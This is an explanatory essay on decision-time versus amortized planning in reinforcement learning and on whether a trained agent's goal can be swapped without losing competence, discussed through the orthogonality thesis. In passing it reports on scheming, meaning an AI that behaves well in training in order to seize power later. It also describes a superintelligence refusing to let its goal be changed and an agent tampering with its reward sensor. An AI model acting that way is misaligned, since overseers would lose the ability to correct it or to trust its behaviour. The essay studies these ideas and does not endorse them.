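# Explicit and amortized planning: can a trained agent's goal be separated from its competence?

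## Planning at decision time and planning stored in weights

In artificial intelligence, planning is the computation that leads from an aim to an action. An agent, which is any system that acts in an environment, can plan at the moment of choice. For example, a simple chess program tries out moves in memory, scores the positions they lead to and plays the best move. The computation can also happen in advance, during training, which produces a neural network that turns each position directly into a move without trying any out. Many strong systems combine the two methods.

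The difference matters for the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Defenders of the thesis often cite machines like chess programs, in which a programmer could rewrite the scoring rule and leave everything else unchanged. A trained network usually has no such rule. Its designers may have trained it to win, but the result is a few million numbers, in which the goal of winning and the skill at winning may or may not be separate. Stating the question precisely requires some terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards.

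### Rewards, values and policies

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length survey of the field, describes the standard model. At each time step, the environment is in some state $s$, such as the arrangement of pieces on a board or the joint angles of a robot. The agent picks an action $a$, the environment moves to a new state $s'$, and the agent receives a numerical reward $r = R(s,a)$. The reward function $R$ is the objective, the rule that scores outcomes and so defines what the agent is meant to achieve.

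An agent that grabbed the largest immediate reward would often do badly later, so the quantity to maximize is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on with later ones scaled down:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only the next reward counts, and at 1 a reward counts the same no matter when it comes. In Murphy's example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so agents have a mild incentive to hurry.

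A policy $\pi$ is a rule or network that maps a state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A value function estimates future return. $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ for an agent that follows $\pi$, and $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return for an agent that first takes action $a$ in $s$ and then follows $\pi$. Both depend on the policy and the reward function, so a value function learned under one objective is generally wrong under another.

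A world model predicts what follows from an action, $p(s' \mid s,a)$, but does not by itself rank the outcomes. Murphy includes the reward function in what a model-based agent learns, along with these predictions. When asking about goals, it helps to keep the two separate, because whether a prediction that a door will open is true doesn't depend on whether anyone wants it open.

### Solving each problem, or learning the solutions

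Explicit planning computes an action at decision time by comparing predicted outcomes under the objective. From the present state $s_0$, and looking $H$ steps ahead, the planner solves

$$a_0^* = \arg\max_{a_0}\ \max_{a_1,\dots,a_{H-1}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right], \qquad s_{t+1}\sim p(\cdot \mid s_t,a_t).$$

The world model predicts the states that each sequence of actions would lead to, $R$ scores those states, and the agent takes the first action of the best sequence. It repeats this process at the next state. Reinforcement learning researchers call this decision-time planning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the usual definition requires the agent to use an explicit world model to predict the consequences of actions in its current state.

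All that work is slow, and much of it repeats. A robot that solves a control problem fifty times a second solves nearly the same problem fifty times. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, writes the family of problems as

$$y^\star(x) \in \arg\min_y f(y;x),$$

where $x$ is the context (the robot's present state), $y$ the answer (the torques to apply) and $f$ a cost. Amortized planning fits a function $\hat y_\theta(x)$, typically a network with weights $\theta$, to the solutions of many such problems drawn from a distribution $p(x)$. Amos gives two losses for the fitting:

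$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x)}\,\lVert y^\star(x)-\hat y_\theta(x)\rVert^2 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x)}\, f(\hat y_\theta(x);x).$$

The first makes the network copy known solutions. The second needs no solved examples. It adjusts the weights until the network's own answers score well under $f$. "Amortized" is an accounting term for spreading a cost, and amortizing computation can save a lot of time. In one image-modelling case that Amos measured, a trained network answered a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

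Amos then distinguishes fully amortized models, which map the context to a solution without access to $f$, from semi-amortized models, which query $f$ while computing the solution, typically over several rounds. For example, a semi-amortized model might start from a learned first guess and improve it with a few gradient steps on the actual cost.

In reinforcement learning, this distinction does not separate agents whose goal can change from agents whose goal cannot. Amos treats a policy as a fast answer to the problem $\arg\max_u Q(x,u)$, so the objective $f$ is $-Q$, a learned estimate that already incorporates the reward function. A semi-amortized policy of this sort evaluates its objective at every decision, but a new $R$ would not affect that objective until someone retrained $Q$.

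Beren Millidge popularized this distinction in AI safety with *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay for the company Conjecture. Direct optimization, his name for explicit planning, computes a best response to each new situation as it arises. Amortized optimization applies a mapping learned from a dataset of earlier solutions. Millidge expects the two to fail differently in unfamiliar situations. With enough computation, a direct optimizer can behave in ways that depart arbitrarily far from anything it did before, while an amortized agent can go only as far as its network generalizes. He also expects them to need different amounts of data. A chess program that searches needs the rules and a lot of computing time, while an amortized player would have to see millions of games.

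In the comments on *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a forum summary of the essay, one reader asked how a direct optimizer differs from a language model that always outputs its most probable next word, since the language model also takes an argmax. Another pointed to MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind that plans ahead with a model made of neural networks, as proof that one can build a direct optimizer out of amortized parts. Both remarks are correct, so the distinction must rest on what quantity the agent maximizes when it acts, not on whether it takes an argmax or contains networks. A planner maximizes the score that $R$ assigns to predicted outcomes, whereas the language model maximizes over numbers that training has already fixed.

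An agent with a world model is not necessarily an explicit planner. Some agents use their model only between decisions, to generate imagined experience for training a policy or value function. This is called background planning, and it is amortized in the sense used above because the finished policy acts without the model. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) compares the two styles in domains that demand fast responses. Decision-time planning did worse than background planning when both were in their classical forms, but as well or better in their modern forms, including when the agent had to transfer to a new task.

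### Where the reward enters

Two training rules underlie much of deep reinforcement learning, and each of them shows where the objective goes. Q-learning keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action. After each step, in which the agent took $a$ in $s$, received $r$ and landed in $s'$, the rule nudges the estimate:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a)=(1-\eta)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a)+\eta\,y, \qquad y=r+\gamma\max_{b}Q_{\text{old}}(s',b).$$

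The new estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and a better-informed one, $y$, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, $b$. The learning rate $\eta$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on $y$, so it determines how far the estimate moves toward $y$.

Policy-gradient methods skip the value table and adjust the policy itself. The simplest, REINFORCE, lets the agent play through an episode of $T$ steps and then changes the weights by

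$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\sum_{k=1}^{T}\gamma^{k-1}G_k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_k\mid s_k).$$

The gradient term is the direction in weight space that makes the action $a_k$ more probable in state $s_k$. The return $G_k$ multiplies this term, so actions followed by high returns become more probable and actions followed by negative returns become less probable.

In the first rule the objective appears as $r$, in the second inside $G_k$. Now compare what the trained agents compute when they act:

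$$a=\arg\max_a Q(s,a)\qquad\text{or}\qquad a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s).$$

$R$ appears in neither. If an engineer deleted the reward function after training, the agent would behave exactly as before. Millidge writes in the Conjecture essay that methods like these use the reward only as a source of updates. If training continues during use, $R$ still affects the agent's behavior, but only through further changes to the weights.

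In behavioural cloning, a form of imitation learning, a network learns to reproduce an expert's actions using the first of Amos's two losses. Amos warns that the method assumes no knowledge of what the expert was optimizing. It never uses a reward function, so there is none to replace.

### A corridor with two exits

In a small example, an agent starts in cell 3 of a row of five cells and can step left or right. Entering cell 1 gives a reward of 10, and entering cell 5 gives a reward of 6. Either one ends the episode, and all other steps give no reward. The discount factor is 0.9.

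Each exit is two steps away, so its payoff is discounted once by 0.9. Walking left is worth $0.9\times10=9$ and walking right is worth $0.9\times6=5.4$. A planner computes both values and goes left. A Q-learning agent learns the same behaviour more slowly, because its value estimates spread backwards from the exit over successive episodes. In Murphy's example of Q-learning in a similar corridor with a single reward of 1, the cell beside the exit gets its value of 1 in the first episode, the next cell gets 0.9 in the second, and the one beyond it gets 0.81 in the third.

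Suppose someone cuts the left payoff from 10 to 2 after training. Using the same world model and the new payoffs, the planner calculates $0.9\times2=1.8$ for left and 5.4 for right, so it turns right. The stored values remain the same as before the cut.

| Cell | Stored value, left | Stored value, right | Correct after the cut, left | Correct after the cut, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 8.1 | 2 | 4.86 |
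| 3 | 9 | 7.29 | 4.37 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 6 | 4.86 | 6 |

The stored value for stepping right from cell 3 is 7.29 rather than 5.4 because $Q$ reflects the best continuation, which under the old payoffs was to turn round and collect the 10. The stored values favour left in every cell, although the correct action is now to go right. The Q-learning agent therefore walks to the left exit and earns a discounted 1.8, a third of what the planner gets. A policy network trained by REINFORCE would do the same, since it learned to put nearly all its probability on left.

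If learning resumes, the correction is slow even here. Suppose the learning rate is 1, so that each update completely overwrites the old value, and the agent always takes the action with the higher value. The first trip after the cut corrects only the value of stepping left from cell 2, which drops from 10 to 2. The value of stepping left from cell 3 is still 9, so the second trip also starts to the left. That step lowers the 9 only to 7.29, because the update uses the value of stepping right from cell 2, which is still 8.1 from when the left exit gave a reward of 10. The agent then moves back and forth between the middle cells while the outdated values gradually fall. *Temporally Extended Successor Representations* (2022) found a similar pattern in larger mazes. After the reward moved, agents without a world model kept going to its old location for many episodes, which made them much less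 likely to find the new one.

Hybrid systems fall in between. They search at decision time but use trained policies or value functions to guide or shorten the search, as the board-game program AlphaZero does by combining a tree search with a trained network. Suppose the corridor agent searches a few steps ahead with the new payoffs and uses the stored values wherever its search stops. A one-step search reaches no exit, so the agent compares $0.9\times10$ with $0.9\times8.1$ and goes left. A two-step search reaches both exits and uses their new payoffs, but it also includes stepping out and back to cell 3, which still has a stored value of 9. That option scores $0.81\times9=7.29$, which beats the 5.4 for going to the right exit. The search has to run six steps deep before discounting reduces the best score based on an old stored value to about 4.8 and the agent goes right. Replacing the reward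 in a hybrid therefore has some effect, and how much depends on the depth of the search and on how wrong the trained parts have become.

### A test for separability

An objective is separable if someone can replace it while everything else stays fixed, and the agent then pursues the new one competently. To test this, we train an agent for $R$, then replace $R$ with $R'$ wherever it occurs in the finished agent and freeze everything else, including the weights, world model and search procedure. We also train a second agent for $R'$ from the start, with the same design and resources, and score both under $R'$. The first agent's shortfall relative to the second measures how far its goal and competence are from being separable. In the corridor, the planner's shortfall is $5.4-5.4=0$, and the Q-learner's is $5.4-1.8=3.6$.

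The new objective $R'$ has to call for different behaviour. If the left payoff had dropped only to 8, left would still have been correct (7.2 against 5.4), and the Q-learner would have passed without updating its values. The "freeze" also assumes, in the planner's favour, that its world model covers whatever the new goal requires. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that decision-time planners adapt quickly if their model is accurate. A learned model depends on the data it was trained on, and Murphy notes that agents often use their half-trained policy to decide what data to collect. A corridor agent that had gone left from the start might not know what is in cell 5, and it would then fail the test even with a correct planning formula.

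Psychologists have long run a version of this experiment, called reward revaluation, on people and animals. They let the subject learn a task, change what the outcomes are worth, and see whether the subject's behaviour adjusts immediately.

Where an agent falls short, we next need to know how much data and computation it would take to make it as competent at the new objective as it was at the old one. We distinguish four degrees of this requirement.

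**Free replacement.** The agent passes the test for any objective that can be written over its states and actions, and retargeting it requires no work beyond the planning it already does. An explicit planner with an accurate world model and enough time to search has this property.

Some agents' goals can be replaced without loss of competence, but only within a limited family of objectives. Goal-conditioned policies, $\pi(a\mid s,g)$, are one example. The network takes a description of the goal $g$ as an extra input and can switch between goals of the kind it trained on without retraining.

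The successor representation stores, for one policy, how often the agent will visit each state in future, with later visits discounted. Multiplying these discounted visits $M$ by the rewards $r$ gives the value function, $V = Mr$, so new rewards yield new values immediately. But these values are for the old policy, and *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) points out that the new best policy does not follow straightforwardly from them. In the corridor, an agent that stored its visits under "always go left" calculates at once that going left is now worth 1.8. It also calculates that one step right, followed by the old habit of going left, is worth $0.9^3\times2\approx1.46$, so it keeps going left. If it had stored the visits for a route to each exit, the same multiplication would have given 1.8 for left and 5.4 for right, and it would have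 turned right.

People show signs of the same limit. *Predictive representations* (2024) reviews experiments in which participants adapted significantly better to a simple change in rewards than to a change in the transitions between states. When the new rewards required a new policy, participants did only about as well as when the transitions changed.

**Brief retraining.** The frozen agent fails, but retraining it for a small fraction of the original training repairs it. This would be expected if most of what the network has learned, such as how to recognize positions or objects, serves many goals, and only a small part built on top of it depends on the reward.

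In **full retraining**, the repair takes about as much training as starting over. The corridor's value table is close to this case, because cutting one payoff makes five of the table's six numbers wrong. The repair can take even more training than starting over if old habits keep the agent away from the places where it would discover the new reward.

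## The existence argument for arbitrary goals and what it assumes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis and gave it its standard wording. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) treats intelligence and final goals as two axes along which possible agents can vary freely. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. His examples of possible final goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating digits of pi forever, and maximizing the number of paperclips.

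Bostrom's main reason is that an intelligent search for good plans can serve any goal. This describes an explicit planner well. In the corridor, the same search worked for both the old and new payoffs. A trained network may contain no such search, so the reason doesn't automatically apply to it. But the thesis covers more systems than this reason does. Bostrom allows for a system so alien that it has no clear counterparts of beliefs and desires, and says the thesis would still hold if someone could build such a system to pursue any given final goal.

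He adds some caveats. A very simple system might lack the memory for complex motivations, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. An agent may also count as having a motivation only if the motivation plays a working part in its decisions. In a footnote he points out that a combination of goal and intelligence can be logically possible without being easy to produce.

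### Armstrong's argument

Stuart Armstrong, also of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defended a narrower claim at greater length in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He concedes that the thesis is false taken literally, and he sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that the agent would need, say, twenty years each time it checked what it wanted. He argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. He does not try to show that intelligence and goals can vary freely "in any dynamical sense". His claim therefore concerns design-time orthogonality, meaning that someone could build an agent for almost any goal. It leaves open run-time orthogonality, meaning that someone could switch a finished agent's goal while it operates.

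The argument begins with agents that have unlimited resources. Armstrong pairs any measurable goal with a reward signal, which the agent receives for bringing about the states that the goal favours. He then turns to AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reward-maximizing agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. In outline, it follows the policy

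$$\pi^\star=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu},$$

where $\mu$ ranges over the environments, $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that generates $\mu$, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the expected total reward from following $\pi$ in $\mu$. The reward signal enters only through $V$, so one can substitute a different signal and leave the rest of the formula alone. AIXI is incomputable, but computable relatives such as AIXItl approximate it, and they also work with whatever reward signal they receive.

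In an earlier draft, *General purpose intelligence*, posted online for comment in 2012, Armstrong made the stronger claim that these methods work for any utility function, meaning any rule that assigns scores to outcomes. A commenter objected that AIXI can maximize only functions of its own sense data. The programs that AIXI uses to predict its environment can represent the world in any way, so they offer no fixed place where a programmer could attach a value to diamonds, for example. Armstrong accepted the correction, and the published paper refers to reward signals instead. Even this idealized planner's objective can therefore be exchanged only for another function of its sense data. This limit matters because an AIXI that receives reward when a sensor reports diamonds is maximizing the reports, and it might get more of them by tampering with the sensor.

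AIXI also needs more computation than the universe could supply. To extend the argument to agents that could exist, Armstrong imagines giving an AIXI-like being with goal $G$ the task of designing a real-world AI that will accomplish $G$. The being would find the most effective agent that physics and finite computers allow. Although the designer is impossible, the agent it designs is possible if the designer could succeed in the thought experiment.

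The argument has a gap, because the best possible agent for $G$ might still be mediocre. Armstrong tries to close it by listing what someone who denies the thesis must believe about some goal $G$. They must believe that no pattern of reinforcement learning and no evolutionary pressure could produce an efficient agent that follows $G$. They must also believe that a human society with a million years, huge resources and a strong motive to design such an agent would fail, and that a rich society that adopted $G$ as its own aim couldn't achieve it. He calls these extraordinarily strong claims, and they are hard to believe for a goal like making paperclips.

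The argument does not depend on the resulting agent's internal structure. The imagined designer might build a planner with a replaceable scoring rule or a network in which goal and skill are thoroughly mixed. In the second case, the designer could build a different network for a different goal.

### Agents with no utility function to replace

If a programmer builds an agent around a written utility function, the thesis is trivially true for that design, because the programmer could write in a different function. Armstrong concedes that many designs, such as neural networks, genetic algorithms and humans, don't work this way. From then on, he assumes that his agents have no clear, separate utility function and offers other arguments.

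One argument starts from the variety of human goals. If any person has ever had a certain goal, then people who can build human-level AI could probably build one that shares it, in the extreme case by making a digital copy of that person's brain. Human goals range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and designers could extend the range by rewarding the saint for ever more saintly behaviour. This works even if goals and skills can't be separated, since the human brain is one of Armstrong's examples of an agent without a separate utility function. But each new goal requires a new mind or further training of an old one. Armstrong also suggests changing goals directly, for example by taking a charity worker obsessed with saving lives and replacing "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips". He calls this idea more speculative, and it would work only if the mind contained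 something that could be replaced in this way.

Another of Armstrong's proposals puts the replaceable goal outside the trained agent. A person with a gun to their head will work hard at whatever the gunman demands, and is no less able because of the threat. Armstrong imagines an AI that contains both parties. A simple routine measures progress toward $G$ and punishes or erases a capable agent if progress stalls. The agent's only goal is always to survive, but replacing $G$ redirects the whole system. This could provide run-time orthogonality even if the agent's own goal were inseparable from its abilities. However, the agent must already be good at working out how to meet unfamiliar demands. The Q-learning agent in the corridor has only its stored values, so a threat wouldn't help it find the other exit.

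Armstrong also argues from Oracles, superintelligent systems that accurately answer questions about the world, including what would follow from an action. Suppose we attach an Oracle to a human-level AI with goal $G$. The AI can ask about each of its options and choose the one that best serves $G$. This is explicit planning with the Oracle as the world model, so the combined system has a separable objective no matter how the Oracle works. Armstrong adds that any superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its actions and choose the best one, and he finds it implausible that only agents with certain goals could have this skill. This premise assumes that a superintelligence is a planner, but an amortized policy can act as though it had looked ahead without containing a predictor that anyone could extract and use for something else. The Oracle argument therefore supports the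 possibility of a separable superintelligence, but it doesn't show whether we could separate the goal from the skill in a trained one.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung supports the thesis by pointing to how developers already train AI. Dung observes that reinforcement learning can make a system excellent at maximizing almost any reward function, with exceptions such as rewards that come too rarely. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles indefinitely because doing so collected rewards. In these cases an engineer can replace the training objective by changing the reward, then train again to get a different competent agent, even if the trained agent itself has no replaceable objective.

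Dung leaves open whether this extends to the wide range of real-world abilities a superintelligence would need. If only some reward functions can produce those abilities, then the training method limits which goals the resulting superintelligence can have. Agents with other goals might still be possible, but developers would have to find another way to make them.

### Weak and strong forms

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes two forms of the thesis in the Arbital article *Orthogonality Thesis*. In the weak form, for any tractable goal there is some possible agent that pursues it. In the strong form, this agent doesn't have to be twisted, complicated or inefficient, and the only difficulty is that of the goal itself.

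To explain what he means by tractable, Yudkowsky imagines aliens who pay us a million dollars in new wealth for every paperclip. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of paperclips, and an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake should be able to reason about this at least as well. If the aliens instead paid us to make a certain cryptographic hash of the state of the whole universe equal zero, we would have no idea how to do it, and the strong form doesn't imply that any agent would be good at it.

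Yudkowsky also cautions that the thesis is about the whole space of possible designs and that particular architectures may not be orthogonal. AIXItl is one of his examples, since it would be hard to make it care about diamonds rather than its sense data. He adds that some agents' apparent goals may shift as they become more intelligent.

In the comments on the article, he suggests counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximizer could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought 99% confidence in the thesis was much too high even if the standard were only 50% efficiency, though he would then at least call it "very likely". According to the article, Christiano gives some weight to the possibility that only certain goals can remain stable in a powerful AI, perhaps because training can adequately supervise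 only direct functions of sense data. This would be bad for safety, since he considers human values much more likely than paperclips to be among the goals that can't remain stable.

Yudkowsky's efficiency standard compares agents built for different goals, while the separability test measures how well one agent does after its objective changes. The Q-learner in the corridor meets the standard but fails the test. When trained from scratch on either set of payoffs, it earns the maximum possible reward, but neither of the resulting agents has a goal that could be replaced.

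### What separability costs

Beren Millidge is concerned with finished agents. In *Orthogonality is expensive*, he separates orthogonality in design from orthogonality at run time and discusses only the latter. The two claims differ in the order of their quantifiers. Let $C(A,G)$ mean that agent $A$ pursues goal $G$ competently, and let $A_G$ be agent $A$ after someone installs $G$ as its objective and changes nothing else. Then

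$$\text{design time: } \forall G\ \exists A\ \ C(A,G) \qquad\qquad \text{run time: } \exists A\ \forall G\ \ C(A_G,G).$$

The run-time claim implies the design-time claim, because each $A_G$ is itself an agent. The reverse does not follow, because a collection of Q-learners, one for each goal, would make only the design-time claim true.

Millidge argues that developers build agents without run-time orthogonality because full separation is expensive. Part of the expense is computation. Suppose that training a network costs 1,000,000 units, a planned decision costs 1,001 units and a network decision costs 1 unit. These are invented numbers, and we assume that the planner and the network make equally good decisions. For $n$ decisions under one objective, the planner spends $1{,}001n$ and the network spends $1{,}000{,}000+n$. The costs are equal when

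$$n=\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}001-1}=1{,}000,$$

so amortizing pays only above 1,000 decisions per objective. The table shows the cost of 5,000 decisions when they all serve one objective and when they are spread over fifty.

| Work | Planner | New network for each objective | One network, retrained for 10,000 units per new objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 decisions for 1 objective | 5,005,000 | 1,005,000 | 1,005,000 |
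| 100 decisions for each of 50 objectives | 5,005,000 | 50,005,000 | 1,495,000 |

The network uses about a fifth as much compute as the planner for one objective, but ten times as much for fifty objectives if it must be fully retrained for each. If retraining takes only 1% of the original training, the network uses less compute than the planner even with fifty objectives. A developer who wants to be able to change the objective may therefore not need a separable goal, as long as retraining takes little enough compute.

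An agent that has to be ready for any goal must also learn and keep all the information that could matter to some goal. Suppose a situation has 20 yes-or-no features, and only 2 of them affect the current reward, now or later. A network trained on that reward can ignore the other 18, but a world model that has to serve every possible reward must predict all 20. Millidge gives the original deep Q-learning agents as an example of networks that learn only what helps with their own reward. Installing a new reward will not recover the information they ignored.

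The size of this trade-off depends on how much the goals have in common. Millidge describes the trade-off as a consequence of the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that no learning method beats another when averaged over all possible problems, including those with no pattern to learn. Goals in one shared world overlap far more, since physics is useful for making both paperclips and medicines. Yudkowsky relies on this kind of overlap to argue that a paperclip maximizer would be as good at science as an agent with intrinsic curiosity, because it would see that science leads to more paperclips. An agent with one very ambitious goal might therefore learn much of what other ambitious goals require. The extra information should be a heavier burden for a narrow agent, such as a game player, whose task requires little knowledge of anything else.

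Millidge doesn't estimate the size of the trade-off. He places full separation at one end of a range and expects different architectures to fall at different points along it. He writes that humans and powerful deep-learning systems show differing degrees of modularity. He thinks that whether we end up with a single general AI or many specialized ones depends on how steeply the penalty rises with generality.

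In the comments, several readers objected to Millidge's use of the word "orthogonality". One had always considered design-time orthogonality the core of the thesis and was confused until reaching the footnote that drew the distinction. Millidge agreed to move the distinction into the main text and considered "well factoredness" as an alternative name. Another pointed out that the thesis is about what is possible, so intelligence and goals need not be tied together but might be in particular systems. A third wrote that only a very weak form of orthogonality is needed for dangerously unaligned AI to be the default.

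Other readers applied the argument about the difficulty of retargeting to current systems. One predicted that a game-playing agent would be easy to align with power-seeking and hard to align with banter, and that a chatbot would be the reverse. This implies that retargeting is easier when the new goal resembles the old one. Another suggested that foundation models, large networks trained on broad data, can pursue any goal that is plausible under their training distribution.

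A link post of *Orthogonality is expensive* on another forum led to a dispute about how strong the orthogonality thesis needs to be. One commenter said it requires only that, for any goal, there is a possible AI that would pursue it. Another replied that arguments for catastrophe often use a stronger claim, that an AI that starts with a silly goal keeps it while becoming vastly more intelligent. If becoming more intelligent requires an AI to give up some of its original goals, the stronger claim fails even though the existence claim is true.

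### Clean and messy goals

The existence argument and the cost argument both leave open what training produces. Carlsmith, in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, describes two ways in which an advanced network might pursue goals. A clean agent has a "goal slot" and a "goal-pursuing engine", which includes the world model and the capacity for means-ends reasoning. Changing the contents of the slot redirects the engine. A messy agent has a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that different situations activate, and it is hard to say which parts are goals and which are skills or beliefs. Carlsmith regards clean and messy as ends of a spectrum and suspects that humans are somewhere in the middle.

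The best reason to expect clean agents is that we want AI systems to do many different things. A person given an unfamiliar task can reason about how to do it and often do a decent job on the first try. Carlsmith infers that people have some kind of repurposable engine for instrumental reasoning, and that AIs at human level across diverse tasks should have one too. This is good evidence that an agent can be flexible about assigned tasks, but weaker evidence that its final goal can be replaced, because its reasons for accepting those tasks could still be entangled with its competence.

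Messy agents have an advantage when speed matters. A bond trader who has absorbed the right rules of thumb will often do better than one who reasons explicitly about every trade, although the same rules might fail in cryptocurrency trading. Carlsmith also compares two equally intelligent and fit people who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob is an animal rights advocate who wants to donate his wages to animal welfare, and Fred loves doing the work efficiently. Fred will probably do the job better, because the compassion behind Bob's goal will also make him feel horror and pity, which will distract him from the work.

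This example is compatible with Yudkowsky's strong form, since the person who values the work for its own sake is the more capable one, but it weakens the assumption that an agent can perform equally well for purely instrumental reasons. Discussions of scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training as part of a plan to gain power later, often assume that training could give a network a new goal with a small change to its weights, and that the resulting schemer would do the training tasks about as well as an agent that cared about them. Carlsmith writes that if goals and skills are mixed, turning a network into a schemer might require broader changes to its heuristics, tastes and patterns of attention. He doesn't find such messiness reassuring in general, because humans are messy and can still seek power.

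Some critics deny that a trained network has a distinct goal component. They think it has learned many context-dependent habits, and that "goal" is a convenient description of behaviour that fits a pattern. Training an entire network for one task generally works better than assembling it from separately trained, reusable parts, so we shouldn't expect training to create a distinct goal component.

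The critics add that an explicit objective inside a system might not determine what the system does. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes plans for an operation, a second network estimates each plan's risk of a malpractice suit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimated risk. The outcome depends on what the language model tends to propose as well as on the risk estimates. If the model proposes an enormous number of plans, the system may choose one that is rated low-risk because of an error in the estimates, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room instead of performing surgery. Proposing more plans wouldn't necessarily make the system better at devising clever ways to avoid lawsuits.

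The hospital example shows why we can't identify a system's goal by inspecting one component. The hybrid agent in the corridor had the same problem, because its old stored values could outweigh the new payoffs. But the hospital failure depends on the scoring network being unreliable for unusual plans. With a more reliable network, the system could pursue its objective more competently. The general preference for end-to-end training also doesn't rule out a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that itself searches over options using an objective represented inside it. Behaviour alone may not show what a system's goal is, since different combinations of a goal and a planning method can produce the same actions.

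One can also expect messy minds and still be very worried about AI. On one such view, the first minds people build will be collections of makeshift, interconnected parts with no separate goal, and the main challenge is to aim powerful cognition at anything at all. What these minds eventually pursue would depend on how they resolve their internal tensions. A full superintelligence would have resolved most of them and would behave as though it had a particular goal, but by then it wouldn't let anyone change that goal. This view assumes that greater intelligence will make goals more coherent, but not that a mind starts with a goal slot. Humans are at least a partial counterexample to that assumption, since they are the most general intelligence we know and often remain uncertain about what they want.

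### Goals under selection

If an agent's goals and abilities affect each other, greater intelligence might push its goals in a particular direction. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay by lumpenspace, argues for this. The essay accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible in principle, but rejects the expectation that a self-improving AI would keep such a simple goal after realistic training, self-modification and competition.

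The proposed mechanism is that the goal puts the agent holding it at a disadvantage. "Paperclip" is a human-scale concept, and an AI whose understanding of physics keeps changing would have to keep translating it into new terms. It would also have to resist modifications that made its motives more adaptive, while competing with agents that aimed directly at becoming more capable. Lumpenspace expects the winners to value intelligence itself. Human drives for status and exploration supposedly changed in a similar way, leading people to category theory and rockets. Lumpenspace offers no assurance that the winning agents would be kind to humans.

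The evidence for all this is mostly analogy. Lumpenspace doesn't estimate how much computation it would take to translate a simple goal. If it took only a tiny fraction of a superintelligence's computation, selection against the goal could be weak. One commenter observed that ants have been enormously successful by being well adapted to particular environments. Lumpenspace also acknowledges that an AI with a dumb goal might defeat all its rivals before selection could act, and lists this among the outcomes that would count against the essay's view, along with capable models keeping their literal training targets through major changes in their concepts.

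Defenders of the thesis reply that it concerns minds one could build with a deep understanding of intelligence, not minds one would grow through training or competition. Even the strong form allows that growth will favour some goals over others. Yudkowsky likewise describes the thesis as a claim about the logical space of possible designs. But developers currently grow their systems, so on this reading the thesis is little help in predicting which goals those systems are likely to have. Armstrong anticipated this in his 2012 draft, writing that on the eve of the first AIs the thesis would "have pretty much collapsed", because people would know much more about those AIs' probable goals.

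Readers often miss the difference between what is possible and what is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a forum essay, reports an informal poll in which 14 of 16 respondents took the orthogonality thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a version with different wording, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, but the essay is right that an argument for possibility can't establish that intelligence and goals are statistically unrelated.

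### If goals and skills are fused

If all competent trained networks were fused, so that giving one a new goal always required extensive retraining, Bostrom's thesis would still hold. So would Armstrong's restricted version and both of Yudkowsky's forms, because they concern which agents are possible. Armstrong's practical warning that designers can't conclude from an agent's intelligence that its goals are good would also still apply. The game-playing systems that Dung describes became skilled at collecting pointless rewards without anyone switching their goals after training.

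Claims about redirecting a finished agent would be harder to support. Developers couldn't count on correcting a capable agent's goal with a small edit that left its abilities intact. They also couldn't assume that an agent with a hidden goal would do its ordinary work as well as an agent that cared about the work. Any argument that a network competent at one goal would be equally competent at another depends on the network having run-time separability, or at least being easy to retarget. A chess program with a replaceable scoring rule shows that an agent with a separable goal can exist, but it isn't evidence that a trained network works the same way.

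The prediction that an AI will keep an early goal as it becomes more intelligent assumes that the goal is stable, and the fusion of goal and competence could make it less or more stable. Further training to improve a skill might also change the goal, because both depend on the same weights. But trying to change the goal might damage the skill, which would give developers a reason to leave a capable agent's goal alone.

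## Mathematical results on separating a goal from competence

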